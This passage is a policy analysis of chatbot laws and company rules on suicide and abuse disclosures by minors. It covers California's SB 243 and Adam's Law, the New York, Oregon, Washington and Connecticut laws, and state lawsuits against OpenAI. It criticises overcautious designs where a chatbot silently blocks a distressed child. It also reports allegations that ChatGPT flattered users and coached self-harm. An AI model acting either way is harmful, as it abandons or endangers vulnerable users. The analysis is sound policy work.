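*Human review before any alert* would catch many obvious mistakes, such as flagging an essay about consent or a short story with a fight in it. Only six of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined said they had a team of reviewers. The many false alarms in Lawrence suggest that reviewers still let a lot through, perhaps because they would rather bother a school than miss a suicide. Reviewers also see the text without knowing the family. If the girl had written only that she didn't want to be alive, a careful reviewer might have judged the risk correctly and still sent the alert to the man downstairs.

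## Do laws and company rules favour blocking or handing over?

When a user mentions suicide, most US chatbot laws require the company to show a notice that names a crisis service. The company complies whether it shows the notice after stopping the conversation or while continuing it. Twelve states had laws of this kind by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and all twelve require the referral.

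### California and New York

New York's law, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), took effect on 5 November 2025. It bans companies from providing an "AI companion" without a protocol that, at a minimum, detects suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service such as 988. The law covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversation, and companies that break it risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). An article on the legal site Mondaq points out that the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm, so a company can't tell whether a hint is enough to trigger the requirement.

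The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can keep up a relationship over many conversations and can meet a user's social needs. A company may not run one without a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. From July 2027, the company must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notices it issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

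A covered chatbot that silently blocked a suicidal user would therefore break both laws, but one that blocked her and showed a helpline number would probably comply.

It is unclear whether SB 243 would cover the 13-year-old's homework tool if she lived in California. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, thinks the definition may include tutors and assistants even if companionship isn't their main purpose. If the law did cover the tool, her statement that she does not want to be alive would trigger the referral, but her report that an adult at home is hurting her would not, because neither state's crisis protocol mentions abuse. A companion chatbot could answer a child who wrote only about the violence with an error notice and still comply with those provisions.

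### Where the wording encourages blocking

An earlier draft of SB 243 required a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts expressed by a user, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version requires one for "preventing the production" of suicidal or self-harm content to the user, which shifts the focus mainly to what the chatbot writes back. A cautious company could read this wording as covering even a kind reply that mentions suicide.

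The reporting rules could encourage the same mistake. Companies must describe any protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims takes this to include protocols that stop a chatbot from responding to or engaging with a user's suicidal thoughts. The clause requires only a description, and the one before it covers how the company responds to suicidal thoughts, so legislators probably didn't intend chatbots to stay silent. Still, a compliance officer filling in the report may assume that the state expects such a ban.

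The earlier draft would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law drops the audits and requires companies to report referrals instead of detections. With both counts, the state could have worked out how many people a company had identified as suicidal but not referred to help. The referral count alone can't show this, and it also rises when a chatbot shows crisis lines to people who don't need them.

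SB 243's exemption for video games rewards blocking most directly. The law does not apply to a chatbot in a game if it can discuss only the game and cannot discuss mental health or self-harm. A studio can therefore avoid needing a crisis protocol by restricting its characters this way. The exemption is understandable, since few people want to regulate every shopkeeper in a fantasy game. But if a child tells one of these characters that she wants to die, it may reply only about the game, and SB 243 doesn't require it to give her the number of a crisis line.

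### Laws taking effect in 2027

Oregon, Washington and Connecticut have newer laws with provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Oregon | Washington | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot must detect | Suicidal or self-harming thoughts or intent | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders | Suicide, self-harm or imminent violence |
| What the user must get | Contact details and a link for 988, or for a youth line if under 25 | A referral to crisis services, from software or a person | A referral to mental health evaluation and treatment |
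| What else the law restricts | Content that encourages suicide or self-harm | Content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it | Companions for under-18s that could foreseeably encourage self-harm |

Oregon and Washington restrict encouragement, and Washington also restricts instructions. That wording leaves much more room than California's for a conversation about a child's own distress. Both states require companies to publish how many referrals they made.

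Oregon's law also covers users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after getting the crisis line's details. The company must use clinical best practice to decide what "additional intervention" the chatbot provides. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* observes that current laws don't specify how a chatbot should respond when someone refuses a referral, and Oregon's comes closest. As Gluck notes, legislators didn't define the intervention, so it could mean a counsellor joining the chat or just a longer notice. A company could also avoid having to intervene by ending the chat when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, because the requirement applies only if the user continues to express them.

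Both laws would probably exempt the homework tool. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education, and Washington exempts narrowly tailored teaching tools that don't offer open-ended companionship. The more strictly a tool refuses to discuss anything but schoolwork, the more likely it is to qualify for Washington's exemption.

Connecticut's rules for minors could do some good. Among other things, they bar companies from giving under-18s a chatbot that could foreseeably steer them away from professional help, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. They also bar chatbots that offer unlicensed mental health services. But the test, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), is whether it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" the behaviour. Almost any language model can be led into something that resembles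 therapy, so a cautious company may stop it from discussing feelings at all.

Connecticut's legislators probably meant the "imminent violence" trigger for users who threaten others, though it might seem to help an abused child too. The required response is a mental health referral, which would be a strange thing to offer a girl who says a man is about to hit her.

### A duty to alert parents

California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and companies that fail to act could face legal liability, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law, which OpenAI supported, also limits how long minors can talk to chatbots.

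An analysis written for the California Legislature described an earlier version of the bill, which required companies to alert parents within 12 hours, but only if the child's account was linked to the parent's. A parent might not hear about a message sent at 10 p.m. until 10 the next morning. OpenAI has already committed to telling parents within an hour.

This is the strongest legal protection so far for a teenager whose parents would help, but it could require a company to alert the man who is hurting the girl. A company that wants to withhold the alert from parents when a child reports abuse at home needs to ask its lawyers how much freedom it has to choose another recipient.

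Adam's Law also removes an incentive for companies to avoid learning users' ages. SB 243's extra protections for minors apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks has fewer duties. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the new law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. A similar problem remains with detecting risk. If a company must alert a parent only when it detects a risk, a company with a poor classifier will have to send fewer alerts.

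Legislators have been wary of rules that shut children out completely. In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill, citing its "broad restrictions" on conversational AI in a veto message reproduced for the California Legislature. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) similarly favours parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over bans that cut children off from useful tools.

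Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026, the House of Representatives voted 267 to 117 for a package on children's online safety that left out a "duty of care" senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee later advanced four bills, covering chatbots among other things, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a text since.

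### Australia and the United Kingdom

In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that cover AI companion chatbots. The codes took effect in March 2026. They require companies whose chatbots can produce sexual material or material promoting self-harm to keep it away from under-18s, in some cases by checking ages.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to protect children from content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide or self-injury. As passed, it covers search services and services where users share content with one another. A chatbot that talks only to one user and doesn't search the web could fall outside it. In February 2026, the government said it would close this gap by applying the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

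Both sets of rules allow a child to talk about her own distress. A girl who writes that she doesn't want to be alive isn't promoting suicide, and neither is a chatbot that asks whether she is safe. The law distinguishes encouraging suicide from a cry for help, but when a company filters messages with Microsoft's standard classifier, the classifier can give both the same category and severity. A company that relies on the classifier alone will block more than either country's law requires, and may mistakenly believe that the law requires this.

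These rules are also about keeping harmful material from children rather than responding to a crisis. A chatbot that blocks the girl's message without replying has produced no harmful material.

### Why a lawyer might advise a block

A company can easily prove that it blocked a message, because the log records when the filter stopped it and that the model wrote nothing dangerous. A conversation leaves a long transcript for a grieving family's lawyers to read, as in the Raine case. An alert that nobody opened may be even worse for the company, because it records when the company thought a child was in danger.

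The possible penalties are also unequal. In California, a silent block by a covered chatbot might cost the company $1,000 if the injured user had no larger losses, and only if the user realised the company had broken the law and sued. A conversation that ends in a death can bring a wrongful death suit and national attention. A lawyer considering only the risk of being sued would probably recommend the block.

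This argument is weaker than it looks, because silently blocking a message for self-harm leaves a record that the company's software detected a danger and the company offered no help. Companies covered by SB 243 cannot safely avoid this by not checking for self-harm, since the law requires them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The new laws also make silence more expensive. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) points out that several of them, including Oregon's and Washington's, let individuals sue directly, which the law firm thinks may make companies comply more carefully.

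The law now discourages companion chatbots from blocking messages silently, but it gives companies little reason to do more than show a phone number and, in California, automatically message a parent. A trained reviewer costs money and creates more records of what the company knew, and none of the duties described here clearly requires one.

Companies can respond to legal pressure with different designs, however. In September 2025, shortly after Adam Raine's parents sued, both OpenAI and Meta changed how their chatbots respond to distressed teenagers. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reported that Meta's chatbots would block discussion of suicide or self-harm with teenagers and direct them to expert resources instead. OpenAI let the conversation continue and introduced alerts to parents.

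### What the states accuse OpenAI of

Governments have so far sued over what chatbots said to people, as we would expect if talking is legally riskier than blocking. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Florida had sued in June. The main allegations reported from the eight suits concern harmful conversations, and none concerns a child whom ChatGPT turned away.

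Blocks leave little trace, so that pattern doesn't prove that refusals are harmless, but a company deciding what to fix first will notice it. The company may also notice the complaint that ChatGPT simulates compassion. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". A company could respond by making its chatbot colder to everyone, including a child who has just described the worst thing in her life.

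The legal theory supports a different response from the one the examples support. The states are suing under consumer protection law, and they accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A company can answer that accusation by telling the public plainly what its safeguards miss, but not by blocking more messages while still advertising a product as safe for teenagers. The danger is that a company may stop measuring how often its alerts fail, so that it has no known risk to disclose, or may promise less, since every promised alert that doesn't arrive could become evidence of deception.

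The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI strengthen its protections. Such an order could require a filter, a better alert or a human reviewer. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, so other AI companies have reason to watch them. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The states' claims are allegations, and the suits are less than two months old.

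### What companies tell their own models

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are stricter than the state laws in one respect. The constitution it published in January 2026 lets businesses that build on Claude restrict it to a single subject, such as homework. But whatever the business instructs, Claude should still tell people what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should also point them to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

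A homework company therefore can't properly instruct Claude to ignore the girl's wish not to be alive. The rule also covers a child whose life is in danger from someone else, because it isn't limited to companion chatbots or to suicide. But one sentence with an emergency number could satisfy the rule, and it might not apply to violence that doesn't threaten the child's life.

Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should not encourage self-harm and should respond to people at risk with support and crisis resources. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Models should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage teenagers to get support from people offline, and direct those in immediate danger to emergency services. Developers can change the Model Spec's lower-ranking defaults but not its highest-ranking rules.

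The principles for teenagers only help if the model has information that the user may be a teenager. OpenAI estimates ChatGPT users' ages, but a homework company that uses the same model through another service may have to supply that information itself.

Both documents apply only to the model, so they have no effect if Microsoft's input filter stops the girl's message first. The homework company would need to write the same minimum into its own error notice. Even if the message reaches the model, training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a published rule every time.

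### Nobody has to confirm that help arrived

The crisis protocols in the New York, Oregon and Washington chatbot laws, and in California's SB 243, don't require companies to check that help arrived, as the 988 network must. A company can show a user a crisis line number, add the referral to its yearly count and never find out whether the user called. Adam's Law requires an alert to a parent, but an unread email may well satisfy it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules cover what the model tells the user, and neither set requires a business to check what happened next.

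Legislators could fix part of this problem without collecting any child's name. Companies already have to count referrals, so a state could also make them report how many users opened the link, how many alerts a person acknowledged, and how long that took. A company that blocked every disclosure and showed a phone number would still comply, but the public could compare its results with those of a company that paid someone to answer.
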